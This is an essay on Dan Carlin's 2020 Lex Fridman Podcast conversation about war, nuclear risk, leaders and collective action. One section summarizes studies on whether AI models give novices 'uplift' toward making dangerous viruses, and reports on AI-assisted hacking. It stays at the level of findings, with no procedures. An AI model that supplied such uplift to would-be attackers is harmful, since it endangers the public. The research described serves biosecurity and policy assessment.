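# Dan Carlin on the Lex Fridman Podcast: war, AI and the future of civilization

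## The 2020 conversation and its single mention of AI

Dan Carlin is an American podcaster best known for *Hardcore History*, a series of very long narrations of wars, conquests and collapses. Lex Fridman is an American computer scientist who hosts a long-form interview show. In 2020 they talked for nearly three and a half hours, mostly about violence, dictators and whether civilization will last. Artificial intelligence came up once, when Fridman included it in a list of ways human history might end. Carlin did not discuss it in his answer.

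The conversation is still relevant to AI because Carlin spent much of it discussing who can safely hold terrible weapons and why large groups fail to act in time. He did not apply these arguments to AI himself, so any such application is an inference and cannot be treated as his opinion.

### The two men

Carlin worked in talk radio before podcasting. He has a history degree from the University of Colorado Boulder, and his podcast *Hardcore History* gets millions of downloads per episode, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2025). His other show, *Common Sense*, covers current politics. He told Fridman that a political episode is like a new car, which loses half its value when it is driven off the lot, while a history episode should be as good in five years as on the day it comes out.

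The Lex Fridman Podcast episode page describes Carlin as "a historian, political thinker, and podcaster", but he declines the title of historian. In the *Dan Carlin* transcript, he explains that his lack of credentials shaped his show. Since listeners had no reason to trust him, he quoted people they could trust, in what he calls "audio footnotes", and then quoted other historians who disagreed with them. He improvises around those quotations. He had recently thrown out an hour and a half of recording, about six weeks of work, because he did not like how it sounded.

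Carlin's answers to Fridman were closer to thinking aloud than to worked-out positions. He said that he doesn't "really make pronouncements", and he introduced one of his more important suggestions, about self-interest, by saying he had thought about it for thirty seconds.

The first *Hardcore History* episode, "Alexander versus Hitler," ran fifteen or sixteen minutes and gives a fair idea of how Carlin likes to work. In it, he asked whether Alexander the Great would be the worse man if he conquered only to glorify himself, while Hitler believed, as he wrote, that he was acting for the good of the German people. Carlin left the question open in the show and again with Fridman, though he said that motives matter and that results alone cannot settle the judgment. He also admitted that he disliked the exercise because he feels Hitler does not deserve the benefit of the doubt.

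Fridman was born in the Soviet Union in 1983, took his doctorate at Drexel University and has held a research post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He began the podcast in 2018, and AI was its first subject. The episode list in *Lexicap*, compiled by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, opens with the physicist Max Tegmark on his AI book *Life 3.0*. The first ten episodes also include Yoshua Bengio on deep learning and Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI. Episode 83 is with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. By the time Fridman met Carlin, he had spent many hours with people who take AI seriously as a danger, so he was well placed to press Carlin on it.

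### A hotel room in Oregon

Fridman and Carlin met during the Covid-19 pandemic in what Fridman called "a crappy hotel room in the middle of Oregon". Their conversation, *Dan Carlin* (2020), is episode 136 of the Lex Fridman Podcast and lasts 3 hours, 26 minutes and 53 seconds. Fridman released it on 3 November 2020, the day of the US presidential election, and in his introduction called the time one of the most challenging in American history.

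Episode 136 is Carlin's only known appearance on the show. It is the only one with his name in Karpathy's list, which covers nearly all of the first 325 episodes. He is not a guest in any episode from 338 to 436, or in any in the podcast's feed from 451 (October 2024) to 500 (August 2026).

Karpathy also made the transcript, using Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program. It has no speaker labels and omits some short lines, so readers have to infer who is talking from context. This is usually easy in the passages relevant here, because the two men disagree so consistently. Fridman, who credits Carlin and Joe Rogan with making him love podcasts, calls himself "perhaps hopelessly" optimistic. Carlin admits to being "a little cynical" and pushes back on one hopeful idea after another. Fridman ends the conversation by declaring that love is the answer and that Carlin will not get a chance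 to respond.

Most of the conversation was about history and politics, including the Eastern Front, Putin, Genghis Khan and whether anyone could have stopped Hitler. About fifty-two minutes, a quarter of the episode, covered destructive people, the end of civilization, Elon Musk's companies and how to avoid collapse (1:55:12 to 2:47:00 in the chapter times on the Lex Fridman Podcast page).

Fridman had set up this theme in his introduction, where he wondered whether humanity stands "at the precipice of the great filter", a hypothetical barrier that stops most life or civilizations from lasting long enough to spread through space. The galaxy has a huge number of planets, and civilizations have had billions of years to arise and spread, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. So, the reasoning goes, at least one step between lifeless matter and interstellar travel must be very hard. That step may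 lie in our past, perhaps because life almost never begins, in which case humanity has already been lucky. If it lies ahead, most civilizations that reach roughly our level destroy themselves or stall.

Fridman's image of a world on fire assumes the darker version. We cannot tell from the lack of alien signals which version is right, and it is weak evidence about any particular danger, since the argument is the same whatever the barrier is. Fridman returned to the idea shortly before he asked about AI. He compared the puzzle of the missing aliens with the question of why humans are still here if evil on a vast scale is possible. He then gave what he took to be Carlin's reply, that humans have had the tools to destroy themselves for only a few years and the outcome is still undecided.

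### The question about AI

About two hours in, Fridman asked Carlin to bet money on how human civilization would destroy itself or collapse into something that people today could not recognize as progress. He suggested nuclear weapons, a breakdown of society through more traditional kinds of war, engineered pandemics and nanotechnology. He then asked, "Is it artificial intelligence?" and raised the possibility of something nobody can yet expect. He finished by asking whether humanity might instead live forever.

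Those four words are the only discussion of AI in the conversation. Carlin said that his view depended on "the ability for us to focus ourselves collectively", then named environmental damage, which was not on Fridman's list, as the most likely cause of ruin. He discussed only one of Fridman's candidates, nuclear war. He did not say whether he thought AI was dangerous or compare it with any earlier technology. Fridman did not press him, and they moved on to whether charismatic leaders would save the day.

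Fridman asked which thing would kill us, but Carlin answered a different question, about which kind of problem people are worst at solving. A list of technologies would not have helped much to answer it, so he passed over engineered pandemics and nanotechnology as well as AI. The omission is not evidence that he thought AI a minor risk.

Carlin's habits as a storyteller may also have played a part, though this is a guess. The history of nuclear weapons includes the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which he could describe from the point of view of the people involved. AI had no comparable episode in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

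They came close to the subject of AI again in the last few minutes. Fridman asked about the meaning of life, and Carlin said he and Musk had talked about the idea that our world is a simulation, which Carlin pictured as an alien child's ant farm. The best-known argument for that idea comes from Bostrom, the philosopher who had discussed superintelligence with Fridman a few months earlier, but neither Fridman nor Carlin mentioned the connection. Any views Carlin may have expressed about AI elsewhere do not appear in this conversation.

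Carlin had already written a book about civilizations ending, *The End Is Always Near* (2019). The resource list for The Jordan Harbinger Show's *Dan Carlin Apocalyptic Moments in Hardcore History* gives its subtitle as *Apocalyptic Moments, from the Bronze Age Collapse to Nuclear Near Misses*. That range raises the question of whether a society with nuclear weapons can expect to escape what happened to earlier societies.

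One chapter, "Pandemic Prologue?", covered the Black Death and the influenza of 1918. Carlin told Fridman that he had been angry with his publisher for holding him to a deadline. Without it, he would have kept working for months, and the chapter would have come out after Covid-19 arrived and looked like hindsight. The chapter is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since a book about many kinds of catastrophe has a good chance of matching the next one. But it does show that his approach works best on events like plagues, which have come often enough for a reader of history to expect another without knowing when.

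### Two premises behind his answers

Well over an hour after the question about AI, Carlin stated the first of his working assumptions: "History doesn't repeat, but it has a constant, and the constant is us." He said people now act out of love, hate, greed, envy and sex, as the ancients did, while systems of government and ways of living change. When a system happens to resemble an older one, events start to look alike because human nature is the same. He thought this was why Americans keep comparing their country with the late Roman Republic. He compared his own work to watching how a guinea pig responds to different surroundings, such as Asia five hundred years ago or Africa eight hundred years ago.

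The argument depends on both constant human motives and a resemblance between systems. The motives alone do not predict much, because greed and love are present in every period, including peaceful ones, and listing them does not show which will prevail. The prediction therefore rests mostly on the resemblance between systems, which is the part an observer can most easily misjudge. Someone who already fears for the American republic will notice its similarities to Rome and pay less attention to the differences. Carlin seems aware of this, since he claimed only that such cases "rhyme a little" and picked out social media as new.

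Carlin never drew inferences of this kind, but for AI the premise applies only to the people who build AI systems, sell them, steal them or go to war with them. There is no reason to expect their motives to be new. The premise does not cover how a system behaves when it acts on its own, because the guinea pig in Carlin's experiment is human. A record of how humans have responded to new surroundings is poor evidence about what such a system would do.

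He also assumes that people behave better as individuals than in groups. "I trust people on an individual level," he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, but in groups "we're more like a herd" and sink to the lowest common denominator. His example was John F. Kennedy in the Cuban Missile Crisis, whom he credits with holding out against advisers who favored a more warlike course. Kennedy's ethics could decide the matter because the decision was his alone. Carlin likewise has sympathy for the soldier on the front line, but much less for the military as an institution or for the politicians who direct it.

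Carlin himself gave the best reasons to doubt this. He told Fridman he believes some people are born evil. When Fridman predicted that good leaders would emerge in a crisis, Carlin asked whether the leader might just as easily be one who blamed the Jews. Both remarks are compatible with trusting ordinary people, but they are much harder to reconcile with trusting whoever ends up in charge. An arrangement that leaves the decision to someone like Kennedy also leaves it to his successors. Rulers are not a random sample of the population, and ruthless people may well rise to power more often than their numbers would suggest.

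The word "herd" also covers two different problems. People in a crowd can reason badly and agree to something each of them would have rejected alone. Many sensible people can also fail to act together because each is waiting for the others, even if they are all decent. Kennedy's advisers, as Carlin describes them, are an example of the first problem, and the environmental damage he worries about most is closer to the second. If his premise carries over to AI at all, the remedy depends on which problem is involved. A cautious executive who overrules a reckless board might correct bad group judgment, but could do little alone about a race between companies in which each fears that the others will not slow down.

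## War, and whether destructive people can obtain the worst weapons

### Force, armies and the Rhineland

Early in the conversation, Fridman asked whether violence is central to being human or only a tool that people use occasionally. Carlin replied by asking how violence differs from force. He could imagine people giving up violence one day, but he thought force would remain, because only a push the other way, which he called counterforce, can stop a moving object. He used the term for everything from a bystander pulling an attacker off a victim to states halting a political movement.

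Carlin was not sure that the distinction holds. He wondered whether nonviolent force could be enough, and whether violence in a good cause differs from violence in a bad one, without settling either question. He also thought that battles of ideas tend to turn physical, as in Germany before the Nazis took power, when people who could not win by argument turned to coercion. When Fridman asked whether there will always be war, Carlin said it was an open question whether a League of Nations, a United Nations or even a world government could remove the need for armies. Fridman worried that power would corrupt the people at the top of any such body.

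The comparison with physics is limited because a physical law determines how strong the counterforce must be, while in politics somebody has to judge who the aggressor is and how much force is enough. In many wars, both sides have believed they were supplying the counterforce.

Carlin thought that armies distort this judgment. Warriors in a tribal society get their pride and status from fighting, so the society may come to need wars to justify its warriors. He said modern states have the same problem, because having arms and armies creates an incentive to use them, and what a government builds for protection ends up narrowing its choices. He called this the tail wagging the dog. He considered soldiers sent to unnecessary wars victims, like firefighters whose superiors set the fire. He also said that early Americans saw standing armies as a threat to liberty, and that John Quincy Adams would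 be horrified by today's army.

Nuclear weapons count partly against this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, but no state has exploded one in war since 1945. The incentive is probably strongest for weapons that are cheap and deniable, so the argument seems to fit AI hacking tools of that kind better than nuclear missiles.

Carlin cited the Rhineland as a case where counterforce never came. Hitler sent troops into this German region bordering France on 7 March 1936, although the Treaty of Versailles barred them from it. Carlin said that a French military response would have thwarted Hitler, and that Hitler may never have been more nervous in his career. He named Churchill among those who thought Hitler should have been stopped while he was weak.

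Carlin is right that Hitler was nervous. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, remembered him calling the forty-eight hours after the march into the Rhineland the most nerve-racking of his life. Only about three thousand German soldiers went deep into the demilitarized zone, and General Alfred Jodl testified at Nuremberg that the French could have blown them to pieces. William Shirer popularized this view in *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich*, which Fridman had almost finished when he met Carlin.

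Historians who later studied the French side, including Stephen Schuker, have been more doubtful that France had a real chance. The French army had no plan for a quick, limited strike, and its commanders wanted to mobilize first. They also estimated German strength at more than 250,000 men because they counted paramilitary groups. France had a caretaker government with an election weeks away, and Britain was unwilling to fight. A couple of divisions might well have been enough on the ground, but France had no force ready to go, and its government was unwilling to send one. It is also a guess that a retreat would have brought Hitler down, and that removing him would have been enough.

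Carlin disliked his own example because "it almost legitimizes military intervention at a very early stage". He also pointed out that many people in the Allied countries thought Germany should have its own land back, so a sense of justice may have kept them from intervening. His unease is well founded, because in 1936 the evidence against Hitler included troops moving within his own country. A policy of attacking on evidence like that would also hit governments that were never going to start a world war, and nobody would know afterwards which ones they were. Although Carlin did not make the comparison, a government that wanted to halt a dangerous AI project would face a similar difficulty, since the easiest time to act is also when there is the least evidence.

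### The theory that evil is incompetent

The conversation's sharpest disagreement grew out of a discussion of Nazi antisemitism. Carlin argued that antisemitism had weakened Germany, which drove out Einstein and other Jewish scientists and then diverted needed resources from the war to genocide. Fridman saw "the darkest possible silver lining" in the possibility that hatred of Jews had kept Germany from getting nuclear weapons first.

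Fridman then generalized this into a theory he had discussed with his father, a physicist. His father believes terrorists have not exploded a nuclear weapon because the kind of people who would do so are not good enough at their job. The theory is that "the more evil you are, the less able you are." Fridman reasoned that pure hatred rests on conspiracy theories, so the people it consumes lose the firm grip on reality needed to engineer a bomb.

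"I straight up don't agree with that," Carlin said. He pointed to Osama bin Laden, whose plan to fly hijacked airliners into buildings still amazed him, and said that evil genius is "almost proverbial". He added that terrorists do not need nuclear weapons, because simple means such as fire could bring down a society if used repeatedly in the right places. Finally, he argued that the nuclear age has been too short to prove anything.

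The German case does not support the theory as well as Fridman hoped. Scientists who had fled fascism did help build the American bomb, but Germany also put far fewer resources into its own project than the United States did. The regime's delusions about Jews did not stop it from building the first long-range ballistic missile, since people who are deranged about one subject can still be competent in others. Stalin is an even harder case for the theory, because Fridman had said earlier that Stalin brought more evil into the world than almost anyone, and Stalin's government tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

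Fridman answered that people who do terrible things well must sincerely believe they are doing good, as he thought Stalin did. But this makes the theory true by definition, because no example could refute it if competent mass murderers do not count as evil when they have an ideology. It also leaves the people they threaten no safer. Fridman noticed the problem. After saying that it is hard to construct an ideology that justifies destroying millions of lives, he added that he was already contradicting himself.

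A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Building a terrible weapon usually takes many skilled people working together for years. Most people with those skills have better things to do, and a group that hides from the police and punishes dissent will be bad at finding its own mistakes. This would make competent destroyers rare but not impossible, and with the worst weapons, one exception may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

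Bin Laden is not a counterexample to this weaker version. He was good at planning and at choosing people, but the September 11 attacks needed no new weapon. Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons but never managed to use either. Carlin's example shows that malicious people can be skilled, but not whether they have the right skills often enough to produce a bomb.

Carlin also credited states with preventing nuclear terrorism. He said governments had kept nuclear weapons under tight control until about thirty years before the conversation, and that when the Soviet Union fell, the great fear was that bankrupt successor states would sell them. He added that dictators such as Saddam Hussein had suppressed terrorists for reasons of their own. If he is right, the lack of attacks reflects state control of the weapons more than the abilities of those who wanted them.

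### The tightrope and the survival calculation

Many decades had passed without a catastrophe, and Fridman pressed his point by asking, "So why are we still here?" Carlin answered that citing those decades was like a 150-year-old person boasting of one good year. If that year stands for the 75 years from 1945 to 2020, the comparison makes civilization about 11,000 years old, roughly the time since farming began.

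He then recalled, a little uncertainly, Bertrand Russell's remark that it is unreasonable to expect a man to walk a tightrope for fifty years. In the version usually attributed to Russell, a man may walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but it is unreasonable to expect him to do so for two hundred years without an accident. People generally quote it without citing a source, so the attribution is uncertain.

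In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve earns contempt. He observed that people condemn boys who play it, though they risk only their own lives, but admire statesmen who risk hundreds of millions. Players of chicken choose the danger and can stop, whereas a man who has to keep walking a tightrope will probably fall even if he wants only to stay on it.

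The tightrope argument can be written as a formula. If the risk of catastrophe is *p* every year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 75 years | Chance of surviving 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 82% |
| 1% | 47% | 13% |
| 4% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.04% | practically zero |

Fridman's question gives some reason to doubt the bottom rows, because we would be very unlikely to have survived a risk of 10% a year. But our survival is only weak evidence for choosing between the top two rows. It is about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1% (93% against 47%), so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now favor the lower one by only two to one. Yet the two rates imply very different chances of surviving the next two centuries.

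The record is even less informative about nuclear terrorism. If the danger began when Soviet control broke down, there were only about thirty years of evidence. The chance of thirty years without an attack is 97% at the lower risk and 74% at the higher, so the record favors the lower risk by about 1.3 to one.

The real risk has varied, and was far higher during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962 than in most other months. Near misses are a better guide to it than survival alone. People can ask Fridman's question only if no catastrophe has killed everyone, so some philosophers conclude that survival is even weaker evidence about dangers of that kind. This problem does not apply to a terrorist bomb in one city, because plenty of people would be left to record it.

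Carlin has the stronger argument on the numbers. The calculation supports his claim that the record is short, but not his pessimism, because a short record is also compatible with a very low risk.

### Aum Shinrikyo

We can learn more from actual attempts than from years in which nothing happened. Neither man mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, but it is probably the best test of the competence theory. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members and a lot of money, and it believed an apocalypse was coming. Its members included young, university-trained scientists, some of whom worked on weapons.

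Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. Members tried several times to make and spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but no one is known to have died, and the anthrax was a strain that does not cause disease. Members also released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about twenty people in all and injuring thousands. The subway attack could have been much worse, but the group prepared it in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

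Aum counts against the strong form of the theory, since an apocalyptic cult attracted able people and made a weapon of mass murder. The case fits the weaker version fairly well. Secrecy and devotion to a guru are poor conditions for research, and years of well-funded work produced no working biological weapon. But Aum's biologists failed because they lacked practical knowledge, and perhaps a frank colleague to tell them what they were doing wrong, not because they were evil. A later group might get both the knowledge and the frank advice elsewhere.

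### Whether AI supplies the missing competence

Carlin and Fridman did not ask whether AI could provide that help. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from using an AI system. They usually measure it by comparing people given an AI model with people given only the internet.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best language models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%)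 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is only weak support for the view of Fridman's father, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group thought less of AI's help as the weeks went on.

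Even a modest effect from AI would matter if enough groups tried to build a weapon. Suppose ten groups each have a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that rises to 13%, and at 2.6 times it rises to 23%. The number of groups and the 1% chance are invented, and nobody knows the real figures.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that many were held back by using the wrong materials or method. The usual explanation for why the models helped so little is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. At one stage, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29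 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempts. Twelve completed the stage, so the success rate among those who had a chance was 41%, about twice what it had seemed. The 29 may have been the abler participants, so 41% is best read as an upper limit. But a computer can choose materials, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025.

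Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), some of their colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that people learn in weeks and expert judgment that takes years, and they point to thousands of high-school students who do competent laboratory work. That is a fair objection to treating inexperience as a safeguard, although those students usually have teachers, and Hong's participants had none.

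AI helps much more with work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of eight sets of biology problems. They were 4.16 times as accurate overall, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The models often did even better alone than novices did with their help. But someone who can answer questions about biology may still be far from able to make anything.

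Results from other studies vary considerably. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several, including a 2024 trial with 15 teams that found no significant uplift and an Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a newer trial that tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with a model called Beam than with an existing model, Kimi K3. Beam's users scored lower, but the trial was small and the result was not statistically significant. Because the trial compared two AI models, it is evidence about whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but not about how much danger Kimi K3 had already added.

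All these trials concentrate on novices, but Aum's weapon makers were partly trained people who got stuck, and such people may gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes this point about users with basic university training, who can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. According to the physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five worrying uses of its Claude model in biology in September 2026, and the users were scientists. Hong's trial therefore provides little evidence about how much AI would help a future group like Aum.

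Hacking is different because it can be done entirely on a computer, and AI is already helping attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine software originally designed for testing defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. AI has made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

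This resembles Carlin's point about simple means more than his point about evil genius, because he feared ordinary tools used over and over, and the NCSC describes old weaknesses exploited faster. The NCSC also judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, which fits Carlin's belief that human motives stay the same. But most attackers want money or secrets, so the rise in attacks is evidence about attackers' competence, not about people who want to destroy civilization.

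The most capable AI models are also getting better at hacking. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability". Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Some kinds of hacking no longer fit Fridman's father's assumption that anyone who wants to do great damage must first master the engineering or recruit people who have.

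## Which threat could end civilization, and whether people can act together

### Why Carlin bet on the environment

Carlin bet on environmental damage, which for him included more than climate change, because preventing it would require most of the world to make sacrifices at the same time. He doubted that people could manage that. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if enough people made a sacrifice, but each person has a reason not to. A family that gives up its car bears all the inconvenience, while the benefit is tiny and spread across the planet.

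Carlin thought nuclear war was possible too, but he believed its visible and immediate consequences restrain the people who could start it. In his view, people respond to sudden danger but neglect danger that builds slowly. A president who orders a nuclear strike can expect to lose his own cities within the hour, while someone who clears a forest faces no such immediate consequence.

This is a reason to expect trouble with the environment, but it does not show which threat is worst. The chance that a threat ends civilization is the chance that it arises, times the chance that people fail to stop it, times the chance that failure is fatal. Carlin concentrated on the second factor. The first is also high for the environment, because the damage is already under way. The third is much less certain, because a badly damaged planet might leave civilization poorer and more violent without ending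 it. But Fridman had also asked about collapse, which would take less damage than extinction.

The Covid-19 pandemic, under way as they spoke, did not fit Carlin's rule very well. It was sudden and visible, yet governments outbid one another for masks and many people refused to take precautions. A sudden threat may get people's attention without getting them to cooperate.

### Kennedy and the men around him

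As a contrast, Carlin cited Kennedy's stand against his advisers in the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, known as ExComm, and secretly recorded many of their meetings, so historians can check Carlin's account against the recordings.

The recordings support much of it. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library and the first person outside ExComm to hear them, had expected Kennedy to be a relentless Cold Warrior. In History News Network's *When John Kennedy Stood Alone and Saved Us from Catastrophe*, he concludes that Kennedy "often stood virtually alone" against warlike advice. On 19 October the head of the Air Force, Curtis LeMay, compared a naval blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and called for immediate military action. Kennedy reminded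 the chiefs that a Soviet strike on American cities could cause 80 to 100 million casualties. Three days later, two leading senators, Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright, pressed him to invade, and he refused them too.

Carlin's version fits the first day much less well. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) reports that Kennedy told ExComm on 16 October, "We're going to take out those missiles." That afternoon Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, urged him to explore a peaceful solution before any air strike. The next morning Stevenson sent him a memorandum arguing that nuclear bases anywhere should be open to negotiation, which pointed towards trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. George Ball, a senior State Department official, also argued against a surprise attack. Sherwin (2012), in *One Step from Nuclear War*, thinks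 Stevenson and Ball helped change Kennedy's mind, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial. Within forty-eight hours Kennedy was privately steering ExComm towards a blockade.

Kennedy was most isolated on 27 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly offered the missile trade. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern writes that nearly all of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to reject the offer. But Kennedy saw that the alternative was hundreds of air sorties and perhaps an invasion, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey." He sent his brother Robert to accept the offer in secret.

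If the advisers had prevailed, they would have been acting on bad information. The CIA estimated that there were 10,000 to 12,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000. Sherwin notes that the troops also had battlefield nuclear weapons the agency did not know about.

Part of the legend comes from Kennedy himself. After the crisis, two journalists close to him published an article that praised his nerve and accused Stevenson of wanting "a Munich." Kornbluh reports that Kennedy had seen the passage on Stevenson in advance and, according to one of the journalists, edited drafts. The missile trade stayed hidden for about 27 years. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, added another distortion by presenting Robert as a dove, although Stern hears him on the tapes pressing for an invasion. Carlin was right that the president resisted his advisers, but the president also changed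 his mind because at least two people disagreed with him early and had a way to reach him.

### Khrushchev, Arkhipov and luck

Kennedy could not have ended the crisis alone. Sherwin credits the avoidance of war to Khrushchev's wish to prevent it, ahead of Kennedy's decision to offer him a way out. The Soviet leadership's notes from 28 October, published as Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), are very brief. Khrushchev said that the Soviet side would strike back if attacked, and that it agreed to dismantle the missiles. This decision appears in the notes before the report of Robert Kennedy's secret offer, so Khrushchev may have been ready to back down without it.

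Both leaders had also helped cause the danger. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* quotes the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who called Khrushchev's plan "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble." Kennedy had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and then covert operations against Fidel Castro. He had also gone ahead with activating the missiles in Turkey, which Stern considers a key reason for Khrushchev's decision.

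Other people could have started a war without asking either of them. On 27 October a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American spy plane on his own authority. That night the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, surfaced to charge its batteries while American ships and aircraft surrounded it. Planes flew 20 to 30 meters above it, shining searchlights and firing their guns. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought he was under attack. He ordered a dive and called for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, according to the account that National Security Archive (2022) prefers. A signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo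 officer.

The evidence for this is thin. Most of it comes from men who were not on the conning tower, including the commander of a different submarine. Arkhipov gave one known public talk about the incident, in 1997, and did not describe his own part in it. In Sherwin's account, by contrast, the submarine was still underwater, and Savitsky loaded the torpedo as practice depth charges exploded around him. The popular version, in which three officers vote and Arkhipov alone refuses, goes further than the National Security Archive's account. But in all these accounts, Savitsky believed he was under attack and came close to using a nuclear weapon.

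The B-59 incident weakens Carlin's ranking, because he counted on visible consequences to prevent nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev could picture those consequences and had days to think about them. Savitsky had only moments, and he seems to have thought war had already begun, in which case fear of the consequences could no longer prevent it.

The Cuban missile crisis also developed partly over time. Sherwin points out that historians can date it from the thirteen days in October, from the first missile shipments thirteen weeks earlier, or from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. He traces the root cause to the role that nuclear weapons had come to play between the United States and the Soviet Union over 17 years. On that view, the leaders neglected a slowly growing danger until it became an emergency, and then had to rely partly on luck.

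### Whether a leader would save the day

Fridman responded to Carlin's pessimism by hoping that a crisis would produce good leaders. He also believed that most people have more kindness than hatred in them, so these leaders would have plenty of kindness to draw on.

Germany after the First World War supports Carlin's reply that the leader may be a Hitler. Its crisis produced a charismatic leader who united millions of people against the Jews and Germany's neighbors. A frightened public wants someone decisive but can't reliably predict what that person will do.

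Carlin also doubted that leaders matter as much as Fridman assumed. The great man theory is the view that exceptional individuals, rather than wider trends and forces, decide the course of history. Carlin pointed out that without Hitler, Germans would still have had the lost war, the hated peace treaty and the economic collapse that made his rise possible. Somebody else might have exploited those conditions, though perhaps without the same obsession with race or appetite for war.

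This is in tension with the credit Carlin gave Kennedy. Both views can hold if an individual matters most when he controls a single decision for a few days, as Kennedy did, and least when millions of people have to change how they live. But then Fridman's leader could help most with the threats Carlin already worried about less.

Carlin objected to Fridman's argument about kindness, saying that self-interest matters more than love or evil. Even if Fridman is right about kindness, Carlin's objection could still hold, because kind people also drive to work and heat their homes.

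### How numbers change the odds of agreement

The formula for surviving many years of risk also shows why agreement is harder with more parties. If each party independently agrees with probability 0.9, the chance that all *n* agree is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five parties and 12% for twenty.

Fridman hoped for a "ripple effect," in which one person's good conduct encourages others. That would mean the decisions in the calculation are not independent. Suppose cooperation catches on four times out of five, and each party then agrees with probability 0.99. The rest of the time, each agrees with probability 0.54. Each party's overall chance of agreeing is still 0.9.

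| How the parties decide | All 5 agree | All 20 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59% | 12% |
| Under each other's influence | 77% | 65% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that Fridman's point could matter a lot. Ripples spread refusal as well as cooperation. In the one case in five where cooperation does not catch on, only about eleven of the twenty parties agree, and so few would almost never agree if each decided independently.

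The calculation also assumes that a single refusal would wreck the agreement. If eighteen out of twenty were enough, the chance of success would rise from 12% to 68%, still assuming that each decides independently. Carlin spoke of sacrifice from most of the world, not from everyone, so the large number of people involved does not by itself justify his pessimism. He also has to be right that most people would refuse if left to themselves.

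### The Montreal Protocol

The best evidence against Carlin's view is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists warned in the early 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could thin the layer and let in more ultraviolet light. The harm would come slowly, as extra skin cancers and cataracts, and every country's emissions would add to it. This looks like the sort of danger he expected people to neglect.

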